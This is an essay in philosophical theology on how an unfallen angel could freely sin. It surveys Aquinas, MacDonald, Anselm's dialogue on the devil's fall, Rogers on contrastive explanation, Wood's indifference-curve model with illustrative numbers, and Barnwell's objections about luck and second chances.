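Wood thinks we should expect lapses like the father's when little is at stake. He imagines a regular visitor to the Louvre who tries to steal the Mona Lisa. Someone explains that the visitor wanted the painting and simply wasn't thinking about the guards or about whether theft is wrong. This is logically possible, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of what an even remotely rational person did. The angel was much more rational than any museum visitor, and he had more reason to think of God than the visitor has to think of the guards.

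People do sometimes overlook very important things. Experienced pilots have landed without lowering the wheels, although they knew that a plane needs them. But investigators of such accidents look for fatigue, a distraction or an interrupted routine, and they usually find something of the kind. These cases show that a high-stakes lapse is possible in a mind that gets tired and does several things at once, so they support MacDonald less than they seem to.

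He can say that any created mind is finite, and according to Timpe he does make a finite intellect a condition of the first sin. A finite mind can't attend to everything at once, which is a limit rather than a defect. But this limit doesn't explain why the angel left out this fact in particular, when we would expect it to leave out something less important.

Followers of Aquinas face a further difficulty, because in the New Advent text he says that angels have no occasion for comparison or step-by-step reasoning. Someone who reasons in steps can be careless by stopping too early, but it is harder to see how a mind that takes in the whole matter at once could be careless. *The Angelic Will*, a chapter in a handbook of Aquinas's philosophy, describes the devil as refusing obedience "with fullest knowledge" and holds that nothing in his choice was unforeseen. Its point is that the choice is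 irrevocable, because nobody could later tell the devil something he had failed to take into account. If so, it is not obvious what he had failed to consider.

These authors need the lapse in attention to explain the angel's sin. Hoffmann (2020) points out in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall* that anyone who thinks the will acts as the intellect judges best has to find some deficiency in the angel's thinking to account for its acting badly.

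Aquinas's account has one advantage over MacDonald's in that the angel overlooks less. MacDonald's angel leaves God's supreme goodness out of his deliberation altogether. For Aquinas, an angel naturally turns to God in love as the source of his being, and the angel who sinned disregarded only that his final happiness had to come from God as a gift. The happiness was meant for him, and his fault was trying to have it without asking. But the smaller the oversight, the harder it is to see why it should have ruined him for ever.

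### When does the lapse become a fault?

Both accounts require a lapse that is not yet a sin, because a sinful lapse would be the first sin and would itself need explaining. They also require the angel to be responsible for what follows from the lapse, because otherwise his choice would be an honest mistake.

Katherin Rogers, whom Timpe quotes, says that the initial failure cannot be blameworthy, because on MacDonald's own account it is not a voluntary act, or any sort of act. MacDonald maintains that whether we use our ability to reason is sometimes "simply and entirely up to us". Timpe finds this hard to interpret. If it means that the angel decided not to use the ability, there was an act of will before the initial failure. Otherwise, the failure sounds like something that happened to him.

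Aquinas instead blames the agent for choosing while the rule is out of mind. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain called this explanation one of Aquinas's most original philosophical discoveries. Barnwell argues in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery* that it fails. He uses an observation by W. Matthews Grant, another interpreter of Aquinas, that "not considering the rule" can mean either that the rule is absent from the agent's mind or that the agent has it in mind but does not choose by it.

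Barnwell imagines an adulterer who has not been thinking of the rule against adultery, and who was blameless for that until the moment of choice. To be at fault at that moment, he must have been able to recall the rule then without a reminder, so something should have alerted him. If it was the evident wrongness of the act, he was thinking of the rule after all. If he ought to check every act against the rules, what he was thinking beforehand makes no difference, and Aquinas had no need to mention it.

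Suppose instead that the adulterer has the rule in mind but does not choose by it. Aquinas would then be saying that the fault is not failing to choose by the rule, but choosing without choosing by it. Barnwell points out that this is a contradiction. Even if the wording could be repaired, the claim would only state what a sin is, and Aquinas was trying to explain how one comes about.

The argument about the absent rule seems too quick in one respect. Aquinas can agree that we ought to consider the relevant rule whenever we choose, since he says that we are obliged to consider it once we set about the deed. The earlier inattention still matters because it shows that a will could make its first bad choice with nothing bad in it beforehand, which Augustine's regress had made hard to see.

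Barnwell makes a stronger objection when he asks how the agent could have recalled the rule at that moment. A driver who pulls out with his eyes shut is to blame because he knows they are shut. If the angel likewise knew that he was choosing without regard to God's will, he had God's will in mind and chose against it, which is the clear-sighted wrongdoing that MacDonald thinks impossible. If he did not know, it is hard to say what he should have done differently, since nothing in his mind indicated that there was anything to look for.

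## Anselm on the refused gift and the two wills

In *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm tries to explain how a good angel could knowingly do wrong. His devil knows that he ought not to have the thing he wants, and pursues it anyway. The work is a dialogue between a teacher and a student. Whenever the teacher names something the devil lacked, the student asks whether God had withheld it, and the teacher has to look for an earlier explanation.

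### A gift that the devil did not take

The student begins by arguing that God cannot have given the devil the gift of perseverance, because the devil did not persevere. He then asks how God could justly condemn the devil for lacking something God had withheld.

Augustine allowed that God might have helped some angels more than others, but Anselm thinks that God offered perseverance to all of them. The teacher in his dialogue grants that God did not give it to the devil, but denies that this is why the devil lacked it. In Wood's example, John offers Tom a horse. If Tom takes the horse, he has it because John gave it to him. If Tom refuses, John has not given him the horse, because Tom did not take it.

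The student had wrongly assumed that if giving causes receiving, then not giving must cause not receiving. Rain makes a field wet, but one patch may be dry after a storm because the farmer left a tarpaulin over it. Since God did not give perseverance, we can still infer that the devil did not receive it, but this does not establish which fact explains the other.

Perseverance is an odd thing to offer, though. Tom can refuse the horse because the horse is separate from his will. But to have perseverance is to go on willing well, so it is hard to see how an angel could refuse it except by ceasing to will well, which is the fall we wanted to explain. The student raises a similar problem. He asks whether the devil failed to take the gift because he was unable to or because he did not will to, and says that whichever he lacked, the ability or the will, God had not given it to him.

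The teacher replies that God had given the angel both the ability and the will to receive the gift. The student concludes that the angel must have taken it. The teacher denies this, because someone can be able and willing to receive a thing and still not receive it.

### Starting something and not finishing it

To show how this can happen, the teacher asks the student whether he has ever begun something with the will and the power to finish it, and then not finished because his will changed. The student answers, "Often." Goebel's *Anselm von Canterbury über Willensstärke und Willensschwäche*, a German study of strength and weakness of will, opens with this exchange. Goebel counts Anselm among the great medieval theorists of weak will, although Anselm never read Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and had no theory of weakness as a lack of self-control.

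The teacher then asks why the student did not finish. Suppose a woman resolves to give up smoking and lasts three weeks. She failed because she did not persevere in her resolve. We may say this was because she did not will to persevere in it. But she did will that at the start, since anyone who resolves to stop for good also wants to keep the resolve. So we have to say that she did not persevere in willing to persevere, and so on without end. Each new answer repeats the failure at a higher level without explaining it.

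The teacher stops the regress by coining the verb *pervelle*, which combines the Latin for "to will" with a prefix meaning "through" or "to the end". The smoker willed to stop but did not will it to the end. Likewise, the devil received the will and the ability to take perseverance but did not will it to the end.

The student sees that a new word has not answered his question. If the devil did not will to the end what he willed at first, he later lacked the will he had started with. The student asks why the devil would lack it except that he did not receive it, and why he would not receive it except that God did not give it, which is the question the student began with. Still, the exchange has narrowed the problem by shifting attention from a missing power to a change of will, which can have a motive.

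### The miser and the bread

The student thinks that people abandon a thing because they no longer will to keep it. If so, the devil's fall began with an absence, and we can suspect God of causing it by not supplying something.

The teacher reverses the order with the example of a miser who wants to keep his money but also wants bread, which he can get only by spending some of it. He would keep every coin if the bread were free, but he parts with the money because he prefers the bread. His will to give up the money therefore comes before his not willing to keep it.

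In the same way, Anselm says, the devil drove out his good will by willing something he ought not to have willed. He did not lose the good will first and then turn to something else. This gives the teacher his answer to the student's first question. God did not give the devil perseverance because the devil did not take it, and the devil did not take it because he wanted something he could not have along with it.

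Augustine looked for the source of the evil will in a falling short, whereas Anselm starts from a desire for something and treats the falling short as its result. Because a desire can explain a choice, we can see why the miser spent his money without supposing that anyone had failed to give him thrift.

The example doesn't explain why the devil preferred what he did. A hungry miser prefers bread to his coin because he needs it more, but the angel lacked nothing and gave up something worth far more than a coin.

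### What the devil wanted

In the fourth chapter, Anselm says the devil could have willed only justice or what was advantageous to him, since a rational creature wills nothing else. He could not have sinned by willing justice, so he sinned by willing an advantage that he did not have and that God did not mean him to have at that time.

Anselm doesn't know what the advantage was, but he thinks it was a real good that suited an angel's nature, and that God later gave it to the angels who had not grasped at it. An angel who grasped at it is like an heir who forges his father's signature. There is nothing wrong with wanting the inheritance, and it would have been his in a few years, but he takes it before anyone has given it to him.

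Christian tradition also held that the devil wanted to be like God, and the student doubts that such an intelligent creature could have wanted something so absurd. The teacher answers that the devil could want to be like God without aiming at equality with him. He willed something by his own will alone, subject to nobody, which only God may do. In the same way, a clerk who approves his own expenses puts himself in the director's place, even if the sum is small.

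In his earlier dialogue *On Truth*, Anselm defines justice as "rightness of will kept for its own sake". Rightness of will means willing what one ought to will, and the rest of the definition excludes cases that look just from outside. A horse does what it ought to when it grazes, but it has no idea of rightness. A man who gives to the poor to improve his reputation wills something he ought to do, but not because he ought to do it.

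Brower, in *Anselm on Ethics*, explains why it was unusual to set justice beside advantage. Most medieval philosophers recognized a single kind of goodness, which a thing has to the extent that it has developed its nature. A plant is good as a plant if it grows and reproduces well, and a person is good as a person if he has the virtues and activities that complete a human life. Anselm calls something close to this "advantage". For him, justice is a further good that only rational beings can have, and it consists in doing what one ought. These two goods can conflict, at least from the agent's point of view, and duty can require an agent to sacrifice an advantage.

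### Building an angel in stages

The conflict requires an angel who wants both goods, so Anselm asks where those wants came from and why God would give it both. In chapters 12 to 14, the teacher imagines God making an angel one part at a time.

At first, the angel is capable of having a will but does not yet will anything. The teacher argues that the angel can't begin to will by himself, because whatever moves itself to will must first will to do so. Since this angel wills nothing, his first willing has to come from God.

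If this principle applied to every act of will, each act would need an earlier one, and nobody could ever will anything. Anselm needs the principle only for a being that wants nothing. Once an angel wants something, he can move himself to will other things, as a man who wants to be healthy can decide to take his medicine.

Anselm's later *De Concordia* helps make sense of this by distinguishing three things that people call the will: the power of willing, which he compares to a tool; a standing inclination of that power, which he calls an affection; and the use of the power on a particular occasion. Gibson points out in *Anselm on Freedom and Grace* that a just person remains just while asleep, although he is not then willing anything. In the staged creation, God adds affections to the power of willing.

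Next, God gives the angel only the will for happiness. The angel can now will things, but only what he thinks will make him happy, and he wants as much happiness as he can conceive. He will want to be as much like God as possible if he thinks he can. If he can't have the greatest goods, he will want lesser ones, down to the base pleasures that animals enjoy. Nothing in him could make him hold back. Anselm concludes that this angel is neither just nor unjust, whatever he wills, because he wills it by necessity. His willing, like his life, is God's work and gift.

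Then the teacher imagines the angel with only the will for justice. This angel would will only what was fitting, but he could not will otherwise, so Anselm gives him no credit for willing rightly, just as the first angel deserved no blame for his excess. Gibson notes that Anselm elsewhere identifies the will for justice with justice itself, so an angel who had it without being just would be a contradiction. The example therefore cannot describe a being that God might have made, but it can still show that what is willed by necessity earns neither praise nor blame.

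Finally, God gives the angel both wills. The will for happiness can still lead him to seek more than he ought to have, but the will for justice restrains it, so he can also decline. If he keeps to what is right, he deserves happiness and a state in which he can no longer will wrongly, but if he deserts justice, he will lose happiness too.

God could not have avoided the risk by giving angels two wills that never conflict. Gibson explains that such an angel could not will anything unfitting. He would will rightly by necessity, so he would be no more just than the angel with one will. God cannot sin either, but Anselm thinks he is still just because his justice comes from no one else. If a creature could not do otherwise, its good conduct would belong to the one who made it that way.

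Anselm defines freedom as the power to keep rightness of will for its own sake. He knew that it was commonly defined as the ability to sin or not to sin, but he rejects that definition because God and the good angels cannot sin, and he thinks it would be wrong to call them less free for that. The devil's choice was free because he had the power to keep rightness, but his sin was not an exercise of that power. In the same way, only someone who can see can shut his eyes to avoid seeing, but he isn't using his sight when he does so. Gibson reconciles this definition with the example of the staged angel by separating what freedom is from what a creature needs in order to have it. A creature, unlike God, has to be able to go wrong before its going right counts as its own.

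### Can an angel be just by his own doing?

Anselm wants the loyal angel to deserve credit for his justice, although God gave him the will for justice along with everything else. In chapter 18 he says that the angel was able to give himself justice, because he was able to take it away from himself and also able not to. This relies on a distinction in the opening chapter, where the teacher separates making something exist from letting it continue to exist when one could have ended it. We sometimes call the second "causing" too. For example, a guest who could have broken a vase and didn't might loosely be credited with its survival. The loyal angel likewise did not make his justice, but he kept it when he could have thrown it away.

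Anselm has a good reason to keep the angel's achievement modest. Augustine had denied that an angel could make himself better than God made him, and an angel who only keeps what God gave him has not done that.

Gibson thinks that this is not enough, and that Anselm cannot consistently hold both his account of freedom and his account of grace. On Anselm's account of freedom, if something outside a creature makes its justice inevitable, the creature is not just. But he also says that the will for justice "is actually justice itself", and that a creature can get this will only from God. So when God gives an angel this will, God alone has made the angel just. Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas all held that God created the angels with a good will from the first moment, and at that moment no angel had done anything.

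Perhaps the angel did contribute something at that very moment, by refraining from sin, and God gave him justice in response. Gibson asks what reason the angel could have had for refraining. He could not have done it for the sake of justice, because he had no will for justice until God gave it to him. If his reason was unjust, he was not just. The remaining possibility is a neutral reason, like that of a man who leaves his neighbor's pears alone because stealing them is not interesting enough. Gibson argues that if God made someone just in response to that, it would be as manipulative as doing so while the person was not paying attention.

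The same difficulty arises when God restores a person who has fallen. Eleonore Stump, who defends a version of Aquinas's view, suggests that the sinner need only stop resisting. She gives the example of a woman terrified of needles whose doctor gives her good reasons to have an injection. The reasons don't persuade her, but they leave her undecided, so her will no longer rejects the injection. A sinner's will might fall inactive in the same way, and God could then act without overriding a refusal. Gibson replies that Stump's sinner does not choose to become undecided, so she deserves no credit for it. If she did choose it, as in G. Stanley Kane's version, she would have done something good before receiving grace. That is too close to the teaching of Augustine's contemporary Pelagius, whom Augustine opposed for holding that people can become good by their own efforts.

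Gibson concludes that Anselm must make one of two concessions. Anselm can agree with Pelagius that God makes creatures with neither virtue nor vice and leaves them to acquire one or the other. Or he can accept that a creature may be responsible for a good will that God alone has caused, but then he needs another explanation of why God did not make every angel loyal.

Three readers of Gibson's drafts suggested avoiding the problem by separating receiving justice from deserving praise for it. God gives the angel a will for justice in one moment, and in the next the angel keeps it or abandons it. He is good from the first moment but earns credit only by keeping that will. Gibson objects that, in *On Truth*, Anselm says we receive, have and keep rightness of will all at once, and connects having it with deserving praise. Also, if someone could have a will for justice without deserving praise,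 Gibson does not see why he should lose it when he comes to deserve blame.

Gibson is right about the wording of *On Truth*, so anyone who adopts this solution has to correct Anselm a little. The other objection seems weaker. Anselm has already used the miser's case to explain that the devil drove out his good will by willing something incompatible with it. A man who inherits a farm deserves no praise for having it, but he deserves some if he looks after it. If he gambles it away, he loses it because of what he did, not because of a rule that blameworthy people forfeit their farms. An angel who starts out good through no merit of his own also doesn't fit Pelagius's description, because God has given him the virtue he starts with. The drawback is that in his first moment the angel's goodness was not yet his own achievement, but Anselm can probably accept that.

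### What the angel knew

In chapters 21 to 24, Anselm also works out what the angel must and must not have known about the choice. The angel could not have foreseen that he would fall. If he had foreseen it while his will was still good, he would either have wanted to fall, and so have fallen already, or not have wanted to, and so have been miserable before he had done anything wrong. The better he was, the more miserable he would have been.

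The angel knew that he ought not to will what he willed, because a rational creature who did not know this could not be unjust in willing it. He also knew that he would deserve punishment, but not that God would punish him.

Anselm's reason depends on the two wills. The angel was happy and wanted to be happy. If he had been certain that taking the forbidden good would make him wretched, he could not have willed it. His will for happiness would have been enough to keep him loyal, and he would not have been just, any more than the angel with only one will would have been. For his loyalty to be just, he had to be able to think that he might gain by disobeying.

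The student finds it surprising that an angel who knew he would deserve punishment for sinning would not expect to receive it. The teacher answers that God's judgments are hidden from creatures, and that what God may justly do does not determine what he will do. Nobody had yet sinned, so there was no earlier punishment to learn from. The angel could also have thought it unlikely that God would condemn a creature he had made with so much goodness, or would leave incomplete the number of blessed beings he had fixed with great wisdom.

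These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not excuse the angel, because he knew that he was in the wrong. Similarly, a poacher who has never heard of a prosecution may honestly expect the owner to let him off, but he is still guilty if he knows that the deer are not his.

The argument relies on a strong claim about happiness, but many people do things they know will ruin them. Anselm could reply that such people are usually thinking of a distant or uncertain penalty, or are already unhappy, whereas the angel was fully happy and had no bodily craving to blind him. This is plausible, but it makes the fall depend partly on what God had not told the angel. Anselm has to say that God left the angel uninformed to make justice possible, and that the angel could still choose well without the information, which the loyal angels also lacked.

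### Is everything still willed for the sake of happiness?

Anselm's claim that no angel could knowingly will his own misery suggests that the will for happiness is at work in everything a creature does. On Gibson's reading, whenever a creature wills something, even to eat a piece of cake, its will for happiness is effective, and the creature aims at an end that it believes will make it happy. The will for justice is not always effective, but when a rational creature wills something justly, both wills work together. If I think that your cake would make me happy, the will for happiness inclines me to take it, and the will for justice inclines me to ask you first.

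This risks making justice a means to happiness. An angel who kept to what was right because it promised greater happiness would be prudent, but by Anselm's own definition he would not be just, because he would not be keeping rightness for its own sake. The devil's fault in falling would then be miscalculating what would make him happiest.

Brower argues that Anselm separated morality from happiness, at least conceptually, and required agents to act from justice rather than from a desire to be happy. According to Brower, historians usually credit Scotus as the first medieval thinker to do this, but Anselm did it two centuries earlier. Anselm also held that right action leads to happiness in the long run, but a person can believe this without acting for the sake of happiness. Someone may keep a promise to visit a friend because he promised, while knowing that he will enjoy the evening.

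Part of the disagreement is about how the two wills are related. Gibson describes two interpretations. On the "Kantian" one, the wills are desires on the same level for different objects, and the agent may aim at one object without the other. On the "Frankfurtian" one, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the will for happiness supplies ordinary desires and the will for justice is a desire about those desires. A man who wants a third drink but also wants not to act on that desire has desires on both levels. If Anselm thought of justice this way, the will for justice would always be directed at a desire for some advantage, and it would determine which advantages the agent pursued.

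Anselm's account of punishment counts against the view that every act of will aims at happiness. If happiness were an angel's only reason for acting, there would have been no point in hiding the penalty from him, since that would only have made his calculation less accurate. Anselm hides it so that justice, rather than this calculation, can be the angel's reason. *On Free Choice* also supports this reading. There Anselm considers a man who must either lie or die, and insists that the man's will is stronger than the temptation and can hold on to rightness. A man who accepts death rather than lie gives up a great deal of advantage, at least for now.

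But by the same argument, if an angel could not will what he was sure would make him wretched, it seems to follow that he could not have willed justice either if he had been sure that it would make him wretched for ever. Anselm does not have to face this case, because he believes that God will reward the just. The most defensible reading is therefore that an angel can act for the sake of justice, and not for happiness, so long as he doesn't think that he will lose all happiness by it. On this reading the angel could still fall, because he saw a good that would benefit him, had a reason to leave it alone that did not concern his benefit, and did not know that taking it would make him miserable.

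### What God contributed to the evil act

The student's last suspicion is that the devil's act of willing must have come from God, since everything real comes from God and an act of will is something. Anselm replies that an evil will is no less real than a good one and that, as a will, it is good. So he grants that God causes the act so far as it is real.

On Anselm's view, God does not cause the injustice, because injustice is the absence of justice where justice ought to be, and an absence is not something anyone makes. Anselm compares this to what Christians already said about children conceived in wrongdoing, that God creates the child but has no part in the parents' unjust will. The angel with a single will also lacked justice, but he was not unjust, because he had never received justice and did not owe it. The devil had received justice and given it up, and he still owed it. He could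 not recover it by himself, because no creature can give itself a rightness it lacks.

Anselm deals in the same way with the student's complaint, which Williams sets out, that nobody would shudder at the word "evil" if it stood for nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anselm replies that the word covers both injustice, which is always an absence, and harm, which is sometimes an absence, like blindness, and sometimes something real, like pain or sadness. He says we are frightened by the pain and sadness that follow from the absences.

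It remains unclear what the devil himself added, since his desire for advantage and his desire for justice both came from God-given wills. Rogers, whom Gibson quotes, holds that it was up to the creature that "one desire wins out over the other", and that this was his whole contribution. Anselm can then say that the devil sinned without creating anything. But if the winning out of one desire is something, it should come from God like everything else. If it is nothing, it is hard to see how it can be the deed for which the devil is to blame.

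In chapter 27, the student asks why the devil willed what he ought not to have willed. The teacher answers that he did so "simply because he willed it", and that nothing else pushed or drew his will, which was its own efficient cause and its own effect. Being able to will it does not explain why he did, the teacher argues, since the good angels were equally able and did not.

So Anselm, unlike Augustine, gives the evil will an efficient cause. He accepts that the advantage attracted the devil, who would otherwise have had no reason to reach for it. But every angel felt the same attraction and had the same will for justice to set against it, so neither can explain why the devil gave in and the others did not.

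## Whether the angel's choice can be explained

Anselm's teacher ends by saying that the devil willed wrongly simply because he willed it, which gives the student no new information. Katherin Rogers thinks this is still the right place to stop. Timpe quotes at length from her defence in *Anselm on Freedom* (2008).

### Reasons on both sides

Suppose a nurse in Leeds is offered a better job in Lisbon. She wants the salary, but she also wants to stay near her parents. If she goes, her desire for the salary explains why she went, and if she stays, her desire to be near her parents explains why she stayed. But her desire for the salary doesn't explain why she went rather than stayed, because she would have wanted it just as much if she had stayed. A contrastive explanation would show why she did one thing rather than the other.

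Rogers holds that the devil had a reason for his choice but the choice has no contrastive explanation. The will for happiness gave him a reason to take the forbidden good, and the will for justice gave him a reason to leave it alone. Whatever he had done, we could have said why he did it, but nothing before the choice explains why he preferred one option to the other. Rogers considers the idea that the devil, by choosing, made the reasons for sinning outweigh the others. She decides this doesn't help, because the outweighing would come after the choice it was meant to explain.

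She gives two grounds for accepting this. One is Anselm's rule in *Cur Deus Homo* (*Why God Became Man*) that we should provisionally accept what reason has shown to be so, even if we can't grasp how it can be so. Sin exists and God doesn't cause it, so it must begin in a created will. This argument leaves room for an explanation that we are too limited to find.

Her other reason for saying that a contrastive explanation is impossible is stronger. God depends on nothing else for what he is. He made rational creatures in his own image, and they resemble him in a small way by helping to make their own moral character. Before the devil chose, everything in him and around him had come from God. If any of it explained his preference, God would have been the source of the devil's character.

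If Rogers is right, the missing explanation is a consequence of her theory, not a flaw in it. But her argument will persuade only people who already accept that there was a first sin and that God had no part in it. Timpe is willing to suppose that libertarians can usually do without contrastive explanations, but he still finds the lack of one unsatisfactory here. A sensible nurse might well hesitate between Leeds and Lisbon, but it is much harder to say what reason an unfallen angel could have had for preferring anything to God.

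### Was the devil just unlucky?

Rogers states the main objection to her own view. If nothing about the devil led him to prefer sin, then his preference looks like an accident that happened to him, yet he was damned eternally for it. Rogers (2015), in *Freedom and Self-Creation*, replies that critics look in the devil's character for something that produced his choice, when his choice is what gave him a character of his own. This explains why they find nothing, but it may not reassure them, because if the choice was a matter of luck, the character that came from it was too.

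Barnwell, in *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, strengthens the objection with an argument adapted from Peter van Inwagen. Suppose God keeps returning the devil to exactly the condition he was in before he chose, and after 726 rounds the devil has taken the forbidden good 365 times and left it alone 361 times. We would have to say that he has about an even chance of taking it in round 727. But that round is no different from the others, including the first, so his original choice was also a matter of chance. The argument works equally well if he sins in seven rounds out of ten.

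According to a review of the 2015 book *Freedom and Self-Creation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rogers denies that we can estimate the probability of such a choice, because each one is unique. She accepts that the choice involves some mystery and thinks the dispute about luck comes down to conflicting intuitions. If we can't estimate the probability, Barnwell can't infer the chance of sinning from the proportion of sins. But we can still compare two rounds that are identical up to the moment of choice, after which the devil does different things.

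The objection may rely too heavily on the word "chance". Nobody chooses how a coin lands, but the devil's choice, though open beforehand, was one he made himself, for a reason, knowing that it was wrong. If a man finds a wallet in the street, wavers and pockets it, we don't excuse him on learning that he could just as easily have handed it in, and we blame him partly because he could have. The objection is stronger when we compare the devil with the loyal angels, who were his equals until the moment of choice and whose fates then differed from his for ever.

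The reviewer raises a different difficulty, using a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A manipulator gives a man called Antti two urges, each to do something he would otherwise abhor. Nothing settles which urge he will act on. He acts on one and afterwards approves of what he did. Mele denies that this makes Antti autonomous. The reviewer points out that God likewise gave the angel both of the wills he chose between, and asks what we would say if God had instead given him one will to read Nietzsche and another to eat gravel.

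Anselm can answer part of this. Antti had values of his own for the manipulator to override, whereas a newly made angel had none. And the gravel-eater knows of no obligation that bears on his choice, while Anselm's angel knew that he ought to refuse the forbidden good. The case does show that having two open options is not enough for responsibility, which also depends on what the options are and whether the agent understands them.

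### Wood's economic model

Wood accepts that Anselm and Rogers have shown how the devil's choice could be free, but objects that they treat desire as all or nothing. The devil wanted both goods, like the man who took the cake and left the fortune, so to explain his choice we need to know how much he wanted each.

Asking why the devil chose evil seems to expose God to blame again, since the angels' first desires came from him. If he made them want the forbidden good more, he punished them for acting on preferences he had given them. If he made them want perseverance more, the devil acted against his own preferences, which is irrational. If he made the two desires about equal, he put the angels in a precarious position and punished the ones who happened to choose wrongly.

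Wood tries to solve the problem with the theory that economists use to describe shoppers. A man who likes burgers and hot dogs but prefers burgers may be equally happy with his usual order or one with three fewer burgers and eight more hot dogs. An indifference curve is a line on a graph through all the combinations he likes equally. The theory assumes that more is better, so he will buy the combination at which the highest curve he can reach just touches the line that marks what he can afford. If burgers become cheaper, he will buy a different combination, although his tastes have not changed.

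In the angels' case, the two goods are perseverance and the forbidden good. Instead of money, Wood needs a finite resource that an angel has to divide between them, and he suggests effort, willpower or attention. For example, the more attention we give a book, the less we have for background music. God fixes the shape of the angels' curves and how much of the resource each good requires. Wood supposes that God gave them a balanced desire for both goods but arranged things so that they would at first give more to perseverance.

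Then God commands the angels to take less of the forbidden good than they want and are able to have. Wood compares this to asking them to act as if the good had become more expensive. He regards the command as a gift, because it gives the angels their first chance to put justice ahead of their own benefit. The loyal angels still want the forbidden good as much as before but take less of it, while the devil does not cut back.

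### The model in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Wood. Suppose that each angel has 100 units of attention and gives G units to perseverance and F units to the forbidden good. He values a division at G^0.6 × F^0.4, so perseverance counts for somewhat more. At the best division, one more unit of attention is worth the same whichever good he gives it to. This happens when 0.6/G = 0.4/F, so G is 60 and F is 40.

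Now suppose God limits F to 20, which is simpler to calculate than a price change. An obedient angel gives the other 80 units to perseverance.

| What the angel does | G | F | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the division he likes best | 60 | 40 | 51.0 |
| Obeys the limit | 80 | 20 | 45.9 |
| Gives most of his attention to the forbidden good | 40 | 60 | 47.0 |

The devil would lose about 5 units of value by obeying. He had reason to think that God might not punish him, so disobeying made sense from his own point of view and required no evil desire. But without the command he had no reason to give most of his attention to the forbidden good, since doing so was worth 47.0 units and the alternative was worth 51.0. Wood can therefore say that God made angels who cared more for perseverance, and that one of them still had a motive to disobey.

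Going over a limit is a much smaller act than the revolt Christians describe, so Wood adds two more stages. After disobeying, the devil is delighted to have thwarted God and broods on the forbidden good until he wants it more. In the example, the two exponents might swap, and his best division would become 40 and 60. In the last stage, his desire reinforces itself, and his indifference curves bend the other way, as economists draw them for addictive goods. If the value to him were now G² + 2F², an even split would be worth 7,500, perseverance alone 10,000 and the forbidden good alone 20,000. Giving everything to the forbidden good is worth more to him than any mixture, so he can no longer will justice at all. Wood allows that the three stages might be parts of a single instant.

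### Barnwell's four objections

Barnwell argues that Wood's solution contradicts itself. In Anselm's dialogue, an angel either takes the forbidden good or does not, so Wood suggests that an angel counts as choosing whichever good he gives more units to. But by that rule the devil has chosen perseverance when he falls, because he is still giving it 60 of his 100 units.

Wood could drop the rule and keep another of his suggestions, that attention can be divided. The devil would then sin simply by going over the limit, just as a husband is unfaithful if he gives most of his love to his wife and some to a mistress. Barnwell considers this comparison and rejects it because the angel, unlike the husband, has only two options. So Wood can avoid the contradiction only by moving away from the choice Anselm described.

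The next objection is that the model makes God a tyrant, which Wood had hoped to avoid. The devil suffers for ever because he took a little too much, and he did so by staying where God had put him. The penalty seems to me more troubling than his starting position. If a council lowers the speed limit on a road, a driver who sees the sign but keeps to his old speed breaks the law and is at fault, though nobody would imprison him for life.

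Barnwell doesn't think the later stages make the penalty fairer. If the devil's decline was inevitable once he had disobeyed, his punishment still stems from a small offence. If he could have stopped halfway, then either he would already have fallen, and God would have condemned him for something small, or he would not have, and Wood has put the fall in the wrong place. Anselm thought that even the slightest sin deserved separation from God, so the objection is a bigger problem for Wood than for Anselm.

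Barnwell's most important objection is that Wood's explanation of the devil's fall makes it puzzling that any angel stayed loyal. Wood says the devil chose as he did because rational agents prefer a higher curve to a lower one. The loyal angels chose 45.9 when they could have had 51.0, so by the same standard they were irrational, like the man who chose the cake.

Counting obedience itself as worth something to the angels does not repair the model, because no value we choose gives some angels better reason to obey and others better reason to rebel. God had to give every angel the same desires, or he would be responsible for the difference between them. So if obedience is worth more than about 5 units, they will all obey, and if it is worth less, they will all disobey. If it is worth exactly the difference, they have no preference, and which angels obey is again a matter of luck.

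Wood suggests that the loyal angels may have thought punishment more likely, or may have hoped for a reward. Barnwell's fourth objection is that this brings back the hard problem of how the sin could be the devil's own free act. If God gave some angels better judgment, he is responsible for the result, and if he did not, the devil was unlucky in his calculations. Besides, angels who expected a larger reward for obeying would have been acting prudently, and it is hard to see what credit they would deserve.

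Barnwell also considers the view that two equally well-informed people can disagree without either being unreasonable. Even if this is true, something must lead each person to his view, and for newly made angels that can only be luck or the way God made their minds. He concludes that we must either give God some part in the fall, accept a mystery, or deny that the devil fell.

### Why only one chance?

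In his article on second chances, Barnwell argues that Anselm's account of the devil's freedom conflicts with the finality of his fall. Anselm thought the devil could not recover because he had lost the will for justice, and so could not repent, and because nobody could make amends for him. Christ could make amends for human beings because he belonged to Adam's family, but angels have no common family.

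Barnwell replies that God could change all this. God gave the angel a will for justice once and could give it again, as he does for human beings. He could also make it possible for an angel to make amends. Anselm's angel had to choose without knowing whether God would punish him, and God could put the devil back in that position by wiping his memory.

The only good reason Barnwell can find for God not to offer the devil a second chance is that the devil would have chosen the same way every time. If he would ever have chosen differently, the argument about the 726 rounds applies, and God condemned him for something that came down to chance. But if he would have sinned in each of a billion trials, it is hard to see how he could have done otherwise. We would then need a compatibilist account of his freedom, but Anselm relies on a libertarian one to keep God from being responsible for the sin.

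A libertarian can answer that the devil could have chosen well on any occasion, although he never would have. Barnwell finds this mysterious and thinks that if the devil really could have chosen well, a good God ought to have given him another chance.

If God gave the devil a fresh start each time he sinned, the devil would eventually choose well mainly because God kept giving him chances. With even odds each time, the probability that he would sin ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so he would almost certainly choose well before long. Anselm wanted loyalty to be the angel's own achievement, so he has a reason to limit the number of chances. But that reason does not justify allowing only one, and it is hard to think of a good reason that does when the penalty lasts for ever.

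### Does it help to blame the intellect?

If the angels judged the risk of punishment differently, as Wood suggests, the fall began in the intellect rather than the will. Voluntarist theories make free action depend mainly on the will, while intellectualist theories make it depend mainly on the intellect. Critics often object that voluntarists leave free acts inexplicable. Timpe tests this objection by comparing Rogers, a voluntarist, with MacDonald, who attributes the fall to a lapse of attention. He finds that MacDonald can no more explain the lapse than Rogers can explain the preference.

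Brian Leftow suggested to Timpe that the puzzle comes from giving the angels too simple a psychology. We explain human weakness by appealing to passions, so perhaps angels have them too. A very strong passion makes it likely that someone will give in, and if he does, the passion may explain why. Timpe replies, much as he did to MacDonald, that if the devil could not resist the passion, he was not to blame, and if he could, it is still arbitrary that he did not.

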